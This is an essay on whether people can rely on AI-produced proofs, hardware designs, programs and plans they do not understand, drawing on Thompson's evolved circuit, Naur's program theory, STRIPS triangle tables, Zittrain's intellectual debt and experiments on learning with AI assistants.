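The code was correct, and the team tried to use it. But cleaning it up was more trouble than it was worth, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). So the team threw it away and wrote the eight-dimensional proof properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

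David Bessis and the number theorist Alex Kontorovich have argued that code like this lacks the interfaces and abstractions that would let others build on it. Such an interface does the same job as the lists of properties in the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The final theorem about eight dimensions is a poor interface because few people need that exact statement. People are more likely to want something from the middle of the proof.

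Suppose a proof needs a standard formula from the theory of waves, and the AI system proves it only for the one function the argument uses. The kernel will accept that, but anyone who needs the formula for another function will have to prove it again, even though a general version might have taken only a little more work. Or suppose the system writes its own definition of density when Mathlib already has one. Projects based on Mathlib then can't use any of the new code's theorems about density until somebody proves that the two definitions agree. The lemmas may also have meaningless names and be in no helpful order, so that people can't find the one they want.

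François Charton of the company Axiom is more hopeful. He told Physics World that translation works in both directions, so AI can turn a Lean proof back into a sketch that mathematicians can engage with. That would help explain the proof, but it wouldn't make a lemma more general or reconcile two definitions of density. An AI system could do both if asked, but someone would have to know what to ask for.

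### Is a bad formalization worse than none?

Avigad, Buzzard, Commelin, Topaz and three others want to see nearly all of mathematics formalized, but they warn that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubts is valuable only for what people can do with it, such as exploring generalizations or connecting different fields. They think the 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof. They acknowledge that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result did more, because it removed doubts about a text that hardly anyone could read.

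They consider bad code worse than nothing mainly because of its effect on people. A company that announces a finished formalization takes away much of the credit others could earn by doing it well, and a student or a funder may then decide that the subject is closed. They fear that a grand failure could set the field back decades.

Recent progress weakens one part of this argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column by Konstantin Kakaes, reports that by November Anthropic could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days. If producing millions of lines takes little more than a day, people can replace a bad version instead of being locked into it. Faster formalization does not help a student who has already lost a thesis topic.

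Formalizing known results can also settle doubts. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. He later had to fix problems in the proof, which grew to more than 500 pages. It passed a formal check in November 2026. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Finding those errors would have been useful even if nobody could build on the formalization.

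### Has only the order changed?

One could argue that mathematicians have lost only the usual order of events, in which they understood a theorem before they proved it. Now an AI system may prove it first, and people come to understand it afterwards. OpenAI takes roughly this view of its own releases. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to make sense of the results. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study the refutation of their own hypothesis. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine who digested the unit-distance proof, made a similar comparison in Physics World, saying that particle physicists don't take their measurements by hand and that mathematics had nothing equivalent until now.

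The unit-distance proof and the refutation of ETH fit this view well. In both cases people had a simpler proof within days or weeks, and they knew more about the problem than before the AI result appeared. The Riemann proof fits in part, since after two weeks of work people could explain how the main estimate implies the theorem but not why the estimate holds. The four-colour theorem doesn't fit, unless fifty years is too short a time to judge. Viazovska's results don't fit either, because the understanding came before the code, and the code added almost nothing to it.

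The fast cases may also have been the easy ones. Both proofs settled famous questions, so leading experts dropped other work to read them, and both had prose versions from the start. The nine who simplified the unit-distance proof already knew the number theory, and OpenAI's staff had used an AI system to improve the text. A long proof of a little-known lemma, with an idea that nobody recognises, would have none of these advantages. According to Tao, the online database of Erdős's problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has come forward to check many of them. Some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them.

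Averaging the wait for only the proofs that have been explained is also misleading. Suppose ten opaque proofs appear on the same day. Three are clearly explained within a week, and the other seven are still unexplained after three months. The average wait for the explained proofs is at most a week, but the wait for the other seven is longer than three months by an unknown amount.

Digesting many proofs takes considerable work even if each one is manageable. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. If three specialists needed two weeks to digest the material on each, the total would be 2,232 person-weeks, or about 43 years of work for one person. The world has enough mathematicians to do that once, but doing it every month would be harder, particularly in subjects where only a handful of people could read the proofs at all. AI will reduce the work, as it did for Mazor and Pass, but it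 will also produce more proofs.

Somebody could measure the delay fairly by following all 372 problems and recording when each first had an explanation that a specialist could teach from, and which ones never got one. The two days that O'Donnell and Kintali needed would probably be among the shortest delays.

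## Designs and plans that pass their tests

An unexplained design or plan may fail under untested or changed conditions before anyone understands it. By contrast, if the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, the hypothesis will still hold in a hundred years, whether or not anyone has worked out why the main estimate is true.

Statistics can deal with part of this problem. If engineers test the bent-wire antenna 1,000 times, in conditions picked at random from those it will meet in use, and it never fails, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of uses. A less reliable antenna would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. The engineers don't need to know why the wire is bent the way it is. But if all 1,000 tests took place indoors, they can't use the result to estimate how often the antenna would fail in frost. They would have to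 test it in the cold, or have some reason to think that cold makes no difference.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program to breed an electronic circuit by trial and error. He describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

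This would have been easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the signal, but Thompson allowed neither. The program could use only 100 cells in the corner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one tone repeats every tenth of a millisecond and the other every millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

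A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the two tones' averages, with a small correction so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from parents it picked at random, favouring those with high scores. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped 2.7 bits per string on average.

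Each candidate took about five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The best of the original 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied the input. Around generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer", and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared from the output.

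Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which seemed to rule out about half the circuit. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well. Only 32 cells turned out to matter. To his surprise, they included some that had no path to the output, and fixing one of these severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who deleted every cell that looked unused would have broken the circuit.

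### Other temperatures and other chips

While the circuit was evolving, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of about 31°C. At 31°C the finished circuit had plenty of margin, with steady output for any tone below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The frequencies at which the output switched moved up or down with the temperature. At both extremes the circuit still worked, but it no longer met its specification. The output for the 10 kHz tone kept dropping briefly to zero in the heat, and the 1 kHz tone gave brief pulses of 5 volts in the cold.

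Thompson also expected the circuit to depend on the particular piece of silicon it had evolved on. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on a second chip of the same model. But one of the other 49 circuits in the final population was almost perfect in the new position on the original chip, and after another 100 generations the program found a perfect one. At about 250 seconds per generation, that took around seven hours.

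So Thompson could adapt the circuit without understanding it, by running the search again. This counts against the claim that someone with only a tested result can't adapt it. But he had the measuring equipment attached and knew the circuit needed repair, while someone using it in a telephone on a cold morning would have received only garbled data.

As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, in the hope of evolving a circuit that worked on all of them. He admitted that this might not work, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

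Later work explained part of how the circuit operates. While the input is high, nothing in the circuit seems to change, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output depends correctly on how long it had been high. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate components could do this, and the best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged. The unconnected cells lie beside, or on, the paths of signals whose exact delays matter. The researchers never fully explained the timing, but they established that the circuit returns to the same state whenever the input goes high. It is therefore very unlikely to run well for months and then go wrong because something has built up inside it. Five-second tests could not have shown this, and for anyone who wanted to use the circuit, it was probably more valuable than knowing where the capacitance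 was.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Thompson's tone detector was a demonstration, but AI systems now design parts that industry wants, such as the radio-frequency chips that send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Engineers normally build these chips from familiar components. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues instead use AI that treats the chip as a single object, and the resulting designs are strange but effective, according to Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. Sengupta said, "Humans cannot really understand them."

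Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta describing one amplifier's layout as "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. He now leads a $10 million project with government and industry, announced in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). Others are getting similar results. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes power amplifiers that are more than 30% efficient on chips smaller than a grain of rice. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that an algorithm has made three components of light-based chips up to 500 times smaller.

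The strangest-looking parts of the radio chips are usually the passive ones, pieces of shaped metal that filter, split or combine signals without amplifying them. In inverse design, an engineer specifies how much of the signal should pass through and how much should bounce back at each frequency. A program then searches grid patterns of metal tiles for one that meets the specification.

These layouts are less mysterious than Thompson's circuit. Simulation never reproduced his circuit's behavior, but a simulator can calculate how currents and fields behave in a pattern of metal, including at frequencies nobody has measured. Engineers can therefore explore many untested conditions easily, as far as the simulator is accurate, but they can't tell what each part of the pattern is for by looking at it.

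This makes a faulty layout hard to repair. If the layout is a grid of 64 by 64 tiles and each simulation takes one minute, trying every change to a single tile would take almost three days. If the repair needs two changes, trying all of the roughly 8.4 million pairs would take 16 years. An engineer who recognised one strip as a coil and one gap as a capacitor would know roughly where to make the change.

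*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) investigates whether a language model could do this. The model has to read a layout as an equivalent circuit of ordinary components, then use that reading to repair a failing design with small edits. A field simulation checks the result. The layouts are hard to read because they contain isolated islands of metal and tiles that touch only at their corners. According to the paper, no earlier attempt is known. If a model can do this reliably, engineers will get a reason for each repair, which they can check by testing whether the equivalent circuit predicts the effect of the next edit.

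Instead of repairing a faulty layout, engineers can generate a new one. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces candidates in seconds for a board 8 millimetres square. A second neural network predicts how each candidate will perform, and on average its predictions came within 0.77 decibels of the target, a difference of about 19% in power. To validate the method, the researchers had two designs made. One replaced a standard filter whose gaps were too narrow to manufacture, so the system had adapted a design to a new constraint without anyone explaining why the new pattern worked. When a new design takes seconds, engineers have little reason to learn how to repair the old one, unless many copies of it are already in use, for example in cars.

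Measurement can also provide part of an explanation. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) reports electric-field measurements of an AI-designed filter. A map of the field could show which parts of the pattern do the filtering, while measurements at the terminals show only whether the filter works.

AI-designed hardware doesn't have to be opaque. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 use standard industrial design tools to produce a transmitter for frequencies around 245 GHz. Working semi-autonomously, the agent designed an oscillator, amplifiers, a frequency doubler, an antenna and the connecting networks. If the transmitter turns out to be too weak, an engineer can check these one at a time. Thompson had explained that people divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect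 each other because otherwise they couldn't work out what the system would do. A search program that tests whole designs doesn't need those restrictions and may find something smaller or faster without them. Whoever commissions a design can decide whether the improvement justifies using hardware that nobody can repair.

### Programs without their theory

Software tests have the same limits, but with software the most common change is in what people want the program to do. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers can make such changes well only if they have what he called the program's theory. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory of something can explain it, justify it and answer questions about it, as well as do it. Programmers who have a program's theory can explain how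 each part relates to the activity it serves and why it was written that way, and they can see how best to add something new.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written one that worked well, and Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. B's programmers were highly motivated and had the full program text, extensive documentation and A's advice. Yet in several major cases they proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, and they ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. A's members noticed this instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

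Other programmers in B's organization later took over the compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

B's patches might have passed every test that A's solutions passed, since a clumsy compiler can produce the same output as an elegant one. The difference would appear only when somebody wanted another change. Naur concluded that a program lives only as long as a team that has its theory is in charge of it. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead when they ask for a change that nobody can make sensibly. He thought that a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone, and would do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

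One compiler is not much evidence for such a strong conclusion. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics accepts that language models lack the theory of the programs they work on and tend to extend those programs in odd ways. But codepoetics also argues that a program's text preserves traces of its theory, and that the models are "rather inhumanly good" at following those traces.

In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky worked on recovering structure from programs. As he recalls in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026), his system rearranged a program until it could find patterns from a library of familiar ones, then replaced each pattern with a reference to the library. He hoped the shorter program would be easier to understand. He now suggests judging proofs partly by their length, not counting anything in a shared library.

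A tool like this might have helped group B, because the facilities they overlooked were in the code and the documentation. It couldn't have supplied what group A's members knew but never wrote down, such as which future changes they had designed a facility for.

AI-written programs raise a problem Naur didn't have to consider. If Claude writes a program overnight and nobody studies it, there may never be a person who has its theory. When someone asks Claude for a change a month later, it may have no record of the first night's work except the files. Claude would then be in group B's position, though it reads much faster. It would be in a better position if it had saved its reasons with the code.

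### Plans that record their reasons

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute gave a robot a way to save such reasons more than fifty years ago. The robot's planning program, STRIPS, had a description of each action that listed what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, imagine a robot that has to close a window it can't reach. Leaving out the details, its plan is:

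1. Push box 1 to the window.
2. Climb onto box 1.
3. Close the window.

A checking program would approve this list. But suppose somebody has since left box 2 under the window, so box 1 won't fit. A robot that has only the list can try step 1 again, which will fail, or go on to step 2 and climb onto box 1 in the middle of the room. The list doesn't record that step 1 was meant to get a box under the window, so the robot can't tell that this has already happened.

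Fikes and his colleagues stored plans in what they called triangle tables. A simplified table for this plan has a row for each step and one for the goal. Its columns show where each requirement comes from. The letter b stands for whichever box the robot uses.

| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 | Made true by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1 needs** | the robot can push b; the space under the window is clear | | | |
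| **Step 2 needs** | b can bear the robot's weight | b is under the window | | |
| **Step 3 needs** | the window isn't jammed | b is under the window | the robot is on b | |
| **The goal needs** | | | | the window is closed |

The robot can start at step 2 if the facts in that row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of "Made true by step 2", are all true now. There must be a box under the window that can bear the robot's weight, and the window must not be jammed. Steps 2 and 3 will supply everything else. If these three things are true, the rest of the plan will work, no matter how they came to be true.

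PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans, made this check before every action. It began with the goal and worked backwards until it found a row from which the plan could continue. In the example, the window isn't closed and the robot isn't on a box, but box 2 meets the requirements for starting at step 2. So the robot climbs onto box 2 and closes the window. If box 2 were made of cardboard, it would fail the weight requirement. The robot couldn't start at step 1 either, because the space isn't clear, so the table would show that the old plan no longer applies, and PLANEX would call STRIPS for a new one.

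The system generalized its plans too, by replacing particular boxes, doors and rooms with variables. It couldn't safely replace all of them. If a robot goes into room 2 and then uses an action that only pushes boxes from room 2 to room 1, the plan won't work for any other room. To find out which names mattered, the system repeated its proof that each action was possible, this time with variables, and kept only the restrictions that the proof needed. It generalized a plan for fetching a box from the next room into one that let the robot push the box into a third room instead of the one it had started in.

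The program that Fikes and colleagues wrote also had to avoid generalizing too far. If a plan pushes two boxes to different places, and both variables can stand for the same box, the plan would put one object in two places at once. The program therefore added the condition that the boxes be different. A post that borrows the title of the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports results that beat the best current planners and credits them to two of the paper's ideas, using variables and reasoning backwards from the goal.

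Recording a plan's reasons takes little space. A table for n steps has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 cells, or 10 for three steps and 5,151 for a hundred. Someone who has lost the table can rebuild it from the list of steps and the description of the room and the actions, by finding the step that last made each requirement true. So a validated plan may be hard to repair only because someone kept the steps and threw away the table and the description. A similar record exists for the Riemann proof, but it is far too long to be much help.

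A triangle table contains only the reasons that somebody put into the model, so it wouldn't have kept the warehouse's fire doors clear.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, who studies law and technology at Harvard, says that people who use an answer without knowing why it works take on "intellectual debt" (Zittrain, 2019; Zittrain, 2022). As when borrowing money, they get the benefit at once. They may find the explanation later, but until they do, they are exposed to risks they can't easily see.

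One risk is that an answer fails in unusual circumstances. MIT students altered a photograph of a cat in ways people couldn't see, and Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Another risk comes from systems that affect each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon priced a book about flies by formula. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Zittrain worries most that companies and funders will be satisfied with answers, so fewer people will look for theories.

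One objection is that medicine has long benefited from drugs that nobody could explain. Zittrain makes this point himself. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, includes the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and people took it for headaches for 98 years before an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew its mechanism.

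These drugs show that a tested but unexplained result can be very useful, but they had advantages that many AI designs lack. Before approving a drug, regulators require trials on people similar to those who will take it. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, and a company can withdraw a drug that proves harmful. Human bodies also change much less from year to year than software or financial markets do.

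Testing is weakest for combinations of drugs. Twenty drugs whose mechanisms are unknown can be taken in 190 pairs, and in more than a million combinations of any size. Nobody can run a trial of each, so doctors discover many bad interactions only after patients have suffered them. If pharmacologists know that two drugs block the same enzyme, they can warn against taking them together before anyone has tried it. Learning how aspirin works also gave researchers ideas for better painkillers that they had not gotten from ninety-eight years of its successful use.

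Zittrain accepts some of this debt. He thinks nobody needs a theory of why peanut butter and banana go well together on a pizza, but that people should be more careful with predictions about health. He proposes keeping a kind of balance sheet of where important systems depend on unexplained answers, and giving academics access to the data and algorithms behind those answers. This would help researchers decide which explanations to look for first, though they would also need some idea of how much harm each missing explanation could cause.

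### A rough estimate of the cost

For a design or plan that people use many times, a simple estimate is:

expected loss = uses × share outside tested conditions × difference in the chance of noticing × harm per failure

The third factor is the difference between people who understand the design and people who don't in their chances of noticing, before any harm is done, that a use falls outside the conditions in which the design works.

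To see how this works with invented numbers, suppose a company uses a part 1,000 times and 1% of those uses fall outside the tested conditions. Engineers who understand the part would notice 80% of these cases in time, and engineers who don't would notice 20%, a difference of 0.6. Each failure costs $100,000. The expected loss from not understanding the part is then

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $600,000

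Ten uses fall outside the tested range, and engineers who don't understand the part miss six more of them than engineers who understand it would.

The formula assumes that the part fails every time someone uses it outside the tested conditions without noticing. Thompson's circuit had a wide margin, as do many other designs. If only a quarter of the unnoticed cases led to failure, the loss would be $150,000.

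The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from experience. If the company discovers the limit the first time it matters, because an engineer notices or the part fails, and then avoids those conditions, only the first of the ten cases counts toward the loss. The loss falls to 0.6 × $100,000, or $60,000. This may be why people tolerate unexplained drugs and machines when failures are visible and happen one at a time. Learning helps little if the failures go unseen for years, or if all ten parts are in use on the same cold night.

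If any of the four factors is close to zero, so is the loss. Few people will make the pizza, and a bad one does little harm. A number theorist who needs only the theorem that Lean has checked never goes outside the tested conditions. For Thompson's circuit, an alarm that sounded whenever the chip left the temperature range in which the circuit evolved would remove most of the difference in noticing, at least for temperature. An AI system could do the same for other conditions if it monitored the chip as well as an expert would. But an alarm can respond to a condition only if somebody has thought to measure it, and understanding a design helps people know what to measure.

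More testing may be a better investment than an explanation. In the invented example, engineers who don't understand the part miss eight of the ten cases, which costs $800,000. Understanding the part would reduce that to $200,000. Suppose instead that the company tests the part in a cold chamber, the part passes, and the share of uses outside tested conditions falls from 1% to 0.1%. The expected cost is then $80,000, even though nobody understands the part any better. If the part fails in the chamber, the company finds the limit before its customers do.

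The share of uses outside tested conditions is the hardest number to estimate, because test records don't cover how people will use the part. A company can fit sensors to some of the parts and count how often the temperature leaves the tested range, but it can't count departures in a condition it doesn't record, such as interference from a neighbouring component added a year later.

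## Experiments on people who receive answers without reasons

The estimated loss of $600,000 assumed that engineers notice 80% of risky uses if they understand the part and 20% if they don't. Those percentages were invented, and nobody seems to have measured the difference for a real design or proof. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which some people could get answers from an AI system, others worked without one, and everyone then took a test alone.

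### School mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four 90-minute sessions. A teacher explained a topic and solved examples on the board, and the students practised on similar problems. They then sat an exam without books, notes or laptops, on problems that needed the same concepts.

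During practice, one group of students had only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those students.

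Most users of GPT Base just asked for the answer, so they were somewhat like people who have a result without its reasons. But according to Dolan, GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. A student who copies a wrong method may do badly in the exam because the method is wrong, rather than because nobody explained it. GPT Tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which of these protected its users.

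### The same test with correct answers

A newer set of experiments removes most of this problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" would get a correct one. They recruited 354 American adults online to work on fractions. About half had the assistant for the first twelve problems. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the others.

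Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak participant with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 667 recruits, they used an unaided pretest instead. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, but still statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave 76% against 89%.

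People can do worse after receiving correct answers, but some people in these experiments had stopped trying. In the second fraction experiment, people who had used the assistant skipped 10% of the final problems, compared with 7% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the problems they attempted, they solved about 79%, and the others solved about 83%. Nobody was paid for right answers and the session took 15 minutes, so participants had much less reason to persist than a number theorist who needs to extend a theorem.

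How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may be more interested in fractions.

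Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who weren't allowed to use AI then averaged 56.3% on an unaided test, and students who were allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

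Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. On average, AI raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, while the Turkish students with GPT Base lost 0.19. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from settings where it acted as a coach. The students in their own experiment could use ordinary ChatGPT either way, but they most often used it to explain concepts. Those who had it do the work wrote somewhat better essays at first, but lost that advantage a week later when they had to write alone.

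### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a situation closer to that of someone who has a working result and may later have to repair it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept printing the seconds while other parts of the program ran.

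All participants could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code for both tasks. Afterwards they took a quiz on Trio without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find errors, but not write any code.

The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

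The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had made more errors themselves, a median of three compared with one for those with the assistant. Some of these were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio starts a function and waits for it to finish. Programmers who fixed such an error learned what it looks like. This comparison comes closer than anything else in these experiments to measuring the ability to spot analogous errors, though Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned it.

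They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it:

| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
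| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69%, slightly above the programmers who had no AI. Again, people chose their own methods, and the groups are very small.

The most relevant comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where all six people received working code that they hadn't written. The two who then asked about the code took about four and a half minutes longer in total than the other four and scored more than twice as high. We can't conclude much from two people, but we would expect this difference if an explanation can make up for not having produced the result oneself.

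Retyping the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help. Nine people retyped it and nine pasted it in. Retyping took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores were about the same. Copying a proof line by line probably wouldn't help either.

### Do people notice what they haven't learned?

The Turkish students who had used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, although they did worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the others but had done about the same. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. An analyst who finds every page of a guide to the Riemann proof clear but can't answer a colleague's questions has made the same mistake.

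The programmers seem to have judged their own learning more accurately. Those with the assistant reported learning less than those without it, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or that there were "still a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But they answered after taking the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps.

Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge before the test. Students with and without AI gave almost identical ratings, about 4.8 out of 10, but those with AI scored higher. So people are poor judges of what an AI system has given them until they try to use it, and they don't always overrate it.

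Experts might judge themselves more accurately, because they have spent years finding out which arguments they thought they could reproduce but couldn't. None of these experiments tested whether they do.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

If people lose so much by accepting code they didn't write, software companies should be having problems by now. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this at a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

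The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The requests also got bigger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and colleagues mainly estimate that AI raised each developer's output by about half, but other methods gave smaller effects, one of them only about 14%.

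People read less of the code. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

This is good evidence against large, immediate harm. If developers had been merging code that soon broke in obvious ways, they would have had to undo more of it. The same finding is much weaker evidence that they understood the code, because a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, developers notice half of the faults, and they undo half of the changes whose faults they notice. Then they revert 1%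 of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8%, but developers notice only a quarter of the faults and still undo half of those changes, they also revert 1%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether developers at this company became worse at noticing faults. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They estimate that AI led each developer to make about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the total number of reverts rose even though their share fell.

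A developer can also undo a change by restoring the old version, without knowing why the new one fails. But a change can work perfectly and still make the next one harder. Group B's patches would have done this in Naur's story about the compiler, and nobody would have reverted them, because they worked.

In code repositories created since 2022, a developer who started using AI produced about 44% more pull requests. In older repositories, the increase was only 12% and could have been due to chance. A lack of understanding might explain the difference, because old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, which an AI system can't look up. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

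A more direct test is to ask somebody to extend the code later. He and colleagues cite such an experiment by Borg and colleagues, who found no disadvantage when new developers built on code that others had written with AI. They also cite a study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding. Both findings could be right if the code is clear enough for a newcomer to learn from but the developers who first produced it don't study it.

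### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

People can sometimes recover reasons that an AI system never gave. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision, and became stronger than any person. A grandmaster has excellent reason to trust its moves but may have no idea why they are good.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero and find chess positions that illustrate them. Some of the concepts seemed to go beyond what human players knew. The researchers taught them to four top grandmasters, who all got better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts.

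Unlike the students and programmers, the grandmasters were experts, and they were learning from a system that played better than they did. Their gain also resembles an ability on Hills's list, finding the right conclusion in a similar case. Memorizing AlphaZero's moves in some positions alone would have given them no advantage in others.

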